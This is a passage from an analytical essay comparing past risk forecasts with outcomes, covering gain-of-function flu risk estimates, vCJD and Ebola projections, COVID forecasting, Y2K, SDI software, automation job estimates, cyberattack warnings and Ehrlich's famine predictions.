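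If the strict rules had been preventing a disaster, one should have happened after they were relaxed. None did, so for ordinary gene cloning the warning looks much more like a false alarm than a forecast that prevented what it predicted. By the rule of three, a million experiments without an accident would put the risk below about three in a million per experiment, as long as somebody would have noticed an accident.

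That condition is a problem for the fear about cancer, because a slight rise in tumours decades later would be hard to trace to a laboratory. There is some reassuring evidence about SV40, the virus that had worried Pollack. Early batches of polio vaccine contained it by mistake, and millions of people received a live dose. Later studies have not found a clear increase in cancer among them.

The record is much less informative about toxins and antibiotic resistance. American rules still require special approval for cloning the deadliest toxins, or for making a dangerous germ resistant to a drug doctors need to treat it. Millions of safe experiments of other kinds don't show that these experiments would be safe, so that part of the 1974 warning could still be correct.

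A false alarm can also be a reasonable precaution. In 1974 nobody had any data, the possible harm was enormous, and the moratorium delayed the work by only about seven months. The rules that followed were more burdensome, but the NIH loosened them as the evidence came in. For routine cloning, the later record gives little support to Pollack and Cobb's view that the rules made the technology safe to use, but it doesn't show that the scientists were foolish to stop and check.

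### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion?

The next dispute produced many numbers. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each reported altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ordinary H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new work of this kind while it assessed the risk.

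Two supporters of that pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, thought verbal arguments had made no progress. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they offered a rough calculation instead. American laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated germs had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start uncontrolled spread ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work.

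To estimate the deaths, they assumed that the new virus would infect 24–38% of the world, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. With seven billion people, that gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The published range, 2 million to 1.4 billion, doesn't follow from the article's own inputs.) Averaged over all years, including those in which nothing goes wrong, the toll would be between about 2,000 and well over a million deaths per laboratory-year.

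Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same American records but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory, where ten people had access to the virus. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The table converts his per-worker figures into figures for the whole laboratory.

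| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on record, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Under 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divides by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated workers | No adjustment | 65% fewer infections | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | 80% fewer infections | 5 times |
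| Chance that an infection spreads, before adjustment | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Treated workers give off less virus | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divides by 2 | 2 times |
| Result, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

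The figures in the top row differ for two reasons. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier replaced four with "less than one". He also counted workers instead of laboratories, and the average laboratory in the records had 34 authorised people, compared with ten in his.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered the first point with the rule of three. By that rule, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 680, which is close to the 1 in 500 they had started with. Counting workers was no more reliable, because people with permission to enter a laboratory may rarely go in. Separate records of hours worked in NIH laboratories gave about one infection per 100 full-time years, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting rate per person.

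But most of the gap comes from the three large round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, which together account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much his laboratory's extra equipment and training helped, and assumed a factor of at least ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby called that arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would cut the amount of virus a patient gave off by a factor of five to eight, not 100, and only if someone noticed the exposure in time. They also pointed out that many of the workers in the original accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice.

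Like General Electric's 1966 reactor estimate, Fouchier's calculation treats safeguards as independent when they are not. Drugs and quarantine both fail if nobody knows that a worker has been exposed. If, for example, one infection in ten goes unnoticed and vaccination doesn't change how much virus the worker gives off, the chance of onward spread can't fall below 0.5–6%, which is a tenth of the original range and a thousand times what Fouchier allowed. His precautions also applied only inside his laboratory. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent out material containing anthrax, Ebola or H5N1 because they wrongly thought it was safe.

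Fouchier had better arguments about the virus itself. Adapting a virus to one animal often makes it less dangerous to others, and the true death rate of H5N1 may be far below 60% because mild cases go unrecorded. None of the six ferrets that caught his virus through the air died, but with so few animals, that result is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also noted that the argument about adaptation weakens the case for the experiments, which Fouchier had justified by saying that ferrets help to show which viruses threaten people.

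Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion years is not believable, because the chance that he overlooked something is far greater. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 0.01–0.1% is more believable for an average laboratory, but they agreed that it might be too high for one as careful as Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for a moratorium and Fouchier ran the experiments, so each calculation supported the policy its makers already favoured.

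Past escapes show that the danger is real. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists SARS infections from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing infection spread to people outside the laboratory, one of whom died. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977 and that containment was poor at the time.

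### What a thousand pages added

The NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy, $1.1 million for an independent assessment. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* gives the assessment's length as 1,001 pages. Gryphon built fault trees of laboratory accidents, much as reactor analysts do, and linked them to models of how an outbreak grows.

*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) was good at comparing risks. It reported that most alterations to a virus would not make it more likely to infect a worker, but that some would make the consequences much worse. A flu strain that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients would be more dangerous than any natural strain yet found. The study also covered theft and sabotage, which neither of the earlier calculations had included. If someone secretly infected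 a member of the public with a stolen virus even once in 50 to 200 years, that would add as much risk as all the accidents.

One of Gryphon's conditional forecasts looks good in hindsight. Gryphon thought that the known SARS and MERS coronaviruses were very unlikely to cause a pandemic, but that a modest increase in how easily SARS spread could change that. Four years later, a more transmissible relative of the SARS virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

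Gryphon could not determine the absolute probability of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error accounted for most of the risk and that hardly anyone had measured it in laboratories. The only direct data they found came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For everything else, they used error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

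Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal flu. As an illustration, it calculated that if three infections had gone unreported, those laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used this guess of three and Gryphon's other figures to estimate the risk for altered bird flu. He got about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, roughly 550 times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and 6,000 times higher than the top of Fouchier's.

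Klotz still wanted a ban. He assumed that a pandemic would kill 90 million people, so even this small chance meant an average of 16 deaths per laboratory-year, and no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill that many people. His figure may well be too low, because he used Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic. That was an estimate for seasonal flu, to which most people have some immunity.

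We won't soon learn from experience which of these estimates is right. Fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu viruses of this type in 2017. Even if each had a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic every year, there would be an 87% chance that none of them caused one in ten years. Ritterson and Casagrande recommended collecting reports of near misses from all high-containment laboratories, as American aviation has done since the 1970s. With those reports, researchers could test the assumptions about human error much sooner.

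### Variant CJD

Epidemic forecasts can usually be checked within months or years, but it took longer to check those about mad cow disease in Britain. In 1989 a government working party judged it most unlikely that the disease would affect people. It reasoned by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without apparent harm to anyone who ate them. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. In 1996 doctors identified variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people had caught from infected beef.

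Modellers then tried to predict how many people would die, but they didn't know how many had been infected or how long the disease took to appear. A small number of early cases could mean that few people were infected and the disease appears quickly, or that many were infected and it appears slowly. After ten cases, for example, the eventual total could be 100, if one infected person in ten has already fallen ill, or 100,000, if only one in 10,000 has.

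Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated in 1997 that Britain could have from 75 to 80,000 cases of variant CJD. In 2000 a team at Oxford that included Azra Ghani put the range at 63 to 136,000. Neither forecast was wrong, since both ranges include the total so far, 178. But that total is so near the bottom of both ranges that anyone who planned for the middle would have prepared for far too many patients.

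The forecasts improved once the number of deaths began to fall, because very long incubation periods no longer fitted the data. By 2003 Ghani's group expected about 40 more deaths, with an upper limit of 540, and 57 people died from that year on. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) forecast a long tail of cases from blood transfusions and among people whose genes had seemed to protect them, peaking at about 11 cases a year, with a range from 1 to 65. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports no new cases in Britain since 2016 but still can't rule out more.

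### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014 the CDC projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. In the same model, the epidemic would be almost over by that date if 70% of patients went into treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Newspapers mostly reported the 1.4 million figure. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases.

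The higher figure was a conditional forecast, and its condition did not hold. The CDC's *Ebola in West Africa* credits the projection with speeding up the international response, partly because it showed that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of cases at the peak. If so, the forecast was very valuable because it helped prevent the outcome it projected.

That explanation is only partly convincing. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) compared the projection with reported cases in Liberia up to 31 October. The model had implied about 23,000 cases without further action, and there were 6,525. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the difference. Other care centres and safer burials must have prevented some of the rest, but part of the gap could be model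 error. Washington and Meltzer can't tell how much, because they used the same model to estimate how many cases there would have been without these measures.

The timing also makes it less likely that the projection prevented most of the cases. New cases in Liberia seem to have peaked in the second half of September, around when the projection was published, and most of the treatment units that the United States built there opened too late to receive any Ebola patients. Liberians had already begun to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* puts the turning point later, in mid-October, which would leave more time for foreign help to have had an effect. Even in November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) found that whether Liberia's epidemic appeared to be slowing depended on the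 model.

A scenario in which nothing changes is unlikely in a frightening epidemic. Imperial College London modelled a similar one in March 2020 and projected 2.2 million American deaths from COVID-19 if neither governments nor individuals responded. Americans did a great deal in response, and later had vaccines, yet more than 1.1 million of them died. That death toll doesn't confirm the projection, but it makes the projection hard to dismiss as a wild exaggeration.

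### People against models in the COVID-19 pandemic

Unlike the earlier disputes, the COVID-19 pandemic produced a large set of forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcomes. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered weekly predictions from more than 90 groups. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues scored the forecasts of deaths, comparing 27 models with a baseline in which deaths stayed at the latest week's level. Only about two-thirds of the models beat the baseline. A combination of all the models was the most consistently accurate.

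Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead. Deaths were easier to predict than cases, since most people who will die in the next two or three weeks have already caught the disease. Case forecasts were least accurate at the start of a new wave, when hospitals most needed them.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared human and model forecasts for Germany and Poland from October 2020 to March 2021. Researchers and volunteers looked at recent data and predicted the next four weeks. Bosse's team compared their combined predictions with those of the combined models from the German and Polish version of the Hub. The score penalised ranges that were wide or that missed the outcome.

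In forecasts two weeks ahead, people's error was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths. A likely reason is that people could account for news the models didn't include, such as an approaching lockdown, while the delay from infection to death is regular enough to model well. People were overconfident, giving ranges that contained the outcome too rarely. The study covers two countries and one winter. It tested subjective probabilities from people who could see the data, so it can't show how well they would have done with verbal arguments alone.

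### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees publicly bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Rees had long argued that biotechnology was giving small groups the means to kill on a mass scale, and that one mistake or one fanatic would be enough to cause a disaster. Pinker relied partly on a base rate, since very few bioterror attacks had ever succeeded and the worst of them had killed only a handful of people.

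Rees had tried to make the terms of the bet precise. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes his definition of bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but "rises from inadvertence rather than ...". Casualties would include people who needed hospital treatment, and the bet named the health agencies whose figures would count.

COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties before the deadline. Rees had a strong claim to have won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but he had lost if it came from wild or farmed animals without any laboratory's involvement. The bet was still open in June 2021, when Rees (2021) returned to it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. Four years later, an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China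 had not supplied the necessary records.

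## What happened to the predicted disasters of computing?

Rees and Pinker's bet had a firm deadline, but its outcome still depends on a fact nobody has established. The best-known forecast about computers, that the Y2K bug would cause a disaster, has the same problem. No disaster had happened on 1 January 2000, but people still disagree about whether engineers had prevented one. Other forecasters warned about software that nobody could test properly, machines taking people's jobs and devastating attacks over computer networks. They were generally better at finding weaknesses than at predicting how much damage they would cause.

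### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that stored 1960 as 60 and 2000 as 00 would calculate in 2000 that a 40-year-old was −60. It might also treat a valid credit card as expired or file new records before old ones. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, mentions a case from 1992, when a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". Such errors were familiar and usually easy to correct. People worried because a huge number of systems might go wrong at about the same time.

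The market research firm Gartner made the best-known cost forecast, of up to $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) reports that Gartner simply multiplied the 575 billion lines of code in service by $1.10, the cost of checking and rewriting a line. A rival firm, Input, forecast $56 billion by estimating that the thousand largest companies would spend $28 billion and assuming that this was half the total. Input's analyst argued that 80% of date routines could stay as they were, because the software never used them in calculations. Gartner's research director replied that companies would have to pay to identify those routines.

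Later estimates of what the world spent range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, so Input's forecast was much too low. Gartner's full range, which Tech Monitor gives as $300–600 billion, fits better, but the agreement may be partly circular. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) says that many organisations estimated their costs from lines of code, often at a dollar a line, which is nearly Gartner's formula. Thomas reports that the price per line was expected to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few pennies. Even if the total was about right, the reasoning behind it was wrong.

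Organisations that had to fix the Year 2000 problem sometimes underestimated the cost. In *Familiar Metric Management*, Putnam and Myers contrast the US government's budget of $2.3 billion with consultants' estimates of around $30 billion for the Defense Department alone. The whole federal government ended up spending about $8.5 billion.

The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni made the most prominent forecast of economic damage. In July 1997 he put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 30% or more (Yardeni, 1997). A year later he raised it to 70% and said American output could fall by 5%, as reported in American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*. His verbal argument was that repairs were going too slowly, hardly anyone knew how far other countries had got with theirs, and nervous banks might stop lending to companies that weren't ready.

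In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study, Brown and Campbell (1999) forecast at most a transient effect on growth. They also relied mainly on a verbal argument, that companies had good reason to fix their critical systems because failures would lose them money, and that most had already dealt quickly with some date errors. They were right, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2000) put American growth in the first quarter of 2000 at an annual rate of 5.4%. But they published six weeks before the date change, with 16 months more evidence than Yardeni had when he made his 70% forecast.

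### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Hundreds of computer problems occurred after midnight on 1 January 2000, but few were serious. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst British case, which went unnoticed for months, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, had reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies would have a "mission-critical failure", but the actual failure rate was nowhere near that high.

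The Senate committee judged that the estimated $100 billion spent by the United States had been necessary. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent worldwide was wasted, and that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the rest only if they failed. Thomas and Quiggin had both taken sides before the event. Thomas had led the year 2000 work of a large consultancy, and Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper articles in 1999.

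The best evidence that repairs prevented harm comes from tests in which engineers set the clocks forward. When a Swedish utility tried this at a reactor in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control.

Tests also showed that the most frightening forecasts were the most exaggerated. These forecasts concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

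Evidence from countries that spent little is harder to interpret. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and Italy had no serious trouble. Quiggin thinks this shows that the repairs elsewhere were mostly unnecessary. But Italy did spend money. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 spending per telephone line, a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The gap in total spending was probably wider, since Americans had already been spending heavily for years. Late starters could also use tools and corrected software that others had paid for. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited too. It could have, but not every country could wait, because someone had to develop the tools and correct the software first.

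The research firm IDC compared rich countries with Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam and concluded that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. According to Barton, the head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that those three countries depended much less on computers. Even if IDC was right, the waste was less than a quarter of the $320 billion it estimated the world had spent, far less than the "most" that Quiggin claimed.

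Small businesses are a better comparison because they were in the same country as the firms that spent heavily. The United States had over 23 million of them, and although surveys had found many unprepared, few reported failures. Some may have run standard software that its makers had already corrected, and none had to report problems. Still, this is good evidence that it would have been enough to fix many ordinary systems after they failed.

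Quiggin argues convincingly that managers risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped Y2K repairs and something broke, but almost nothing if they spent too much. It was therefore a poor defence of the spending to say that company boards would never have allowed such sums to go to waste, as the chairman of a House subcommittee reasoned in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000).

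Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear before the date change. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate goes too far because, by the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with an expected three failures in 1999, and therefore with five or six more in 2000. But even six critical failures would not have brought down the world economy.

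On this evidence, repairs to large systems full of dates, such as payrolls and card payments, prevented many failures, but probably not a collapse. The forecasts of collapse assumed that many chips would fail and that failures would spread between companies. Thomas, who defends the repairs, concedes that systems were less tightly linked than people had feared. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre explained the Pentagon's mistakes about other countries in a similar way, saying its analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world did business the way Americans did.

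### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel on its computing and resigned on 28 June 1985, submitting eight short essays with his letter. He told The New York Times (1985) that he had no objection to weapons in general, and he was still a consultant to the Navy.

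In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas started from a difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 15 tonnes, it will hold 12, because a small change in load makes a small change in stress. But a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them, and a large program has so many possible states that testers will only ever see a tiny fraction of them. Programmers make large systems dependable by putting them to use and correcting the errors that turn up.

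David Parnas described several obstacles to writing reliable software for a proposed American missile shield. The software would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose features the Soviet Union would choose and keep secret. The network would have to keep working while an enemy destroyed parts of it. Nobody could stage a realistic test, and a real attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas reviewed the new programming methods of the time and argued that none would remove these obstacles. He concluded that the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its missiles, while the Soviet Union would build more of its own in case the shield worked.

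The argument is purely verbal. It would be the same for five million lines of code as for ten million.

Other computer scientists disagreed. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft found in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, and proof tools have improved greatly since then. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, and Parnas doubted that anyone could write the right specification for an attack they had never seen.

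The programme's own advisers, the Eastport Study Group, had a better reply. They agreed that a single, tightly controlled system would be a mistake, and proposed many battle stations that could each fight largely on their own, which would be simpler to build and test. Parnas answered that the stations would still have to share information about targets, so testing them separately would not show how they behaved together. Defenders also argued, reasonably, that an imperfect shield that stopped most missiles would make a Soviet attack much harder to plan, but this was a different goal from the one Reagan had announced.

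The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993 without deploying a missile shield. Parnas's forecast was about what would happen if someone built the shield, so we can't tell from the outcome whether he was right. The cancellation isn't evidence in his favour either, because the collapse of the Soviet Union and the programme's enormous cost could explain it.

Smaller systems have tested some steps in Parnas's argument. In February 1991, after a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, a rounding error had put its timing off by a third of a second. The battery searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the next day. Parnas had described this kind of error, which comes to light through use and which programmers then fix. Israel's missile defences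 have since stopped most of the missiles in several large attacks, so reliable missile-defence software is clearly possible. But those systems had years of use in combat, and none has faced thousands of nuclear warheads the first time it was used.

Bowyer's later teaching case describes Parnas as arguing that trustworthy SDI software was impossible in principle. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, said more cautiously that it might be impossible. The evidence supports Lin's wording better. Parnas had a strong case that nobody could know beforehand whether the system would work, but that does not show it would fail.

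### A billion hours without a failure

Regulators expect a catastrophic failure in an airliner's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, asked how testing could show that a program was this reliable. By the rule of three, it would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. The program would have to stay the same throughout, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

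Engineers often use *reliability growth models*, a form of trend extrapolation, but these can't establish that a program will run for a billion hours between failures. Engineers record how long the program runs between failures as they remove its faults, fit a curve to those times and extend it. If the time between failures has grown from one hour to 1,000 hours, they would have to extend the curve by another factor of a million to reach a billion. Several curves will usually fit the same data but give very different predictions that far out, and only billions more hours of testing could show which one is right.

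Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, at City University in London, worked out how little a clean record proves. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of realistic length must have been nearly as confident before the test.

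Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and decide the output by vote. As with backup pumps in a reactor, the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities. More than one version failed on 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than expected if failures were independent. The students had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often the versions failed together would again take an impossible amount of testing.

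Some critical software may well meet the target, but tests can't show which programs do. A program can also do exactly what its designers asked and still cause an accident. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor was faulty. The first crash came in October 2018. American regulators then estimated that, without a correction, the fault might cause as many as 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime of about 45 years, or one every three years. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

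### Were 47% of American jobs at risk?

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then described every occupation by nine features that they expected to make automation harder, such as the need for originality, negotiation and manual dexterity. They trained a statistical model on the labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted jobs in occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk.

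Frey and Osborne's model was quantitative, but it had no past cases of automation to learn from. It learned from one group's labels for 70 occupations, so it mostly extended that group's opinions to 632 more. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, but many people who repeated the 47% figure left that out.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2016 and got 9%. They used a survey of what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of those clerks could do their work without teamwork or face-to-face contact, both of which Arntz and her colleagues considered hard to automate. In 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the figure at 10% for the United States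 and 14% across 32 countries.

Estimates that addressed the same question with much the same expert labels differed by a factor of about five, mostly because some assessed whole occupations and others assessed individual jobs. The lower estimates also rely on old opinions about what machines can't do, so they are not necessarily more accurate.

American employment grew by about 20 million in the ten years after the forecast. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a job can be at risk without disappearing. The model's ranking of occupations seems a bigger problem. It gave software developers and writers about a 4% chance of automation and waiters 94%, but since 2022 language models have taken over far more of the work of developers and writers than of waiters. The model was based on the assumption that originality would protect people from automation, and more data on occupations would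 not have corrected that assumption.

Studies of AI's effect on employment so far disagree less than headlines suggest. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. In October 2025 researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young people in a few occupations are a small share of all workers. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar pattern. Unemployment had not clearly risen in exposed occupations, but there were signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for them.

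### An electronic Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computers that would cripple the country. Officials have repeated the phrase ever since, including Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre in 1997. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned that attackers could derail passenger trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

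By late 2026 no cyberattack had killed people on anything like that scale, though cyberattacks had done a lot of harm in other ways. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, much of it to fraud. Criminals also lock the files of companies and hospitals and demand a ransom. A ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024 delayed thousands of appointments and operations, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The most expensive single attack was probably NotPetya in 2017. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage.

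The warnings were right that attackers could reach physical systems. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. When Russia invaded in 2022, it hacked and disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used, but it did far more damage to the power grid with missiles and drones than with hacking. Governments that want to destroy a power station often have more reliable weapons than hacking, and most criminals want their victims to stay in business so they can pay.

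The event that came closest to the fears about the year 2000 was an accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most affected organisations recovered within days, although technicians had to repair many machines one at a time.

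This record is a weaker guide to the future than its length suggests. Nearly all of it comes from attacks that took skilled people a long time to prepare, and AI systems are making that work faster and cheaper. The record also includes no war between major powers. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had got into energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. An attack like the one Panetta described may depend on such a conflict. He also gave neither a date nor a probability, so the lack of such an attack since 2012 doesn't show he was wrong.

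## Did arguments or models better predict population growth and resource shortage?

People who warned about overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s often gave dates, so their forecasts are easier to check than Panetta's undated warning of a cyberattack. Demographers at the United Nations projected the world's population in 2000 roughly 40 years ahead and were wrong by only a few percent. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in words that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, but he was badly wrong. Models of resource use also failed, for much the same reason.

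### The famines that did not come

Ehrlich, of Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. The book begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s, according to Cambridge University Press (2017).

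He argued that population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and that farmers could not keep up. He also argued that birth control would come too late, because the parents of the next generation had already been born.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) was right about the number of people. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports that in 1968 the UN projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the actual number was 4.44 billion. But food per person rose, and the world's death rate fell by about a quarter in the 20 years after the book came out. Famines in the 1970s and 1980s still killed several million people in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere, often because of war or government policy.

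Ehrlich had left out how fast farmers could raise their yields. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain, and with fertiliser and irrigation it helped India more than double its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. Ehrlich had thought India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then it had about 170 million more and had avoided a major famine. He could have foreseen some of this from American corn yields. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out that they stayed flat from 1866 to the mid-1930s and began a steady climb in 1940. By 1968 they had roughly tripled.

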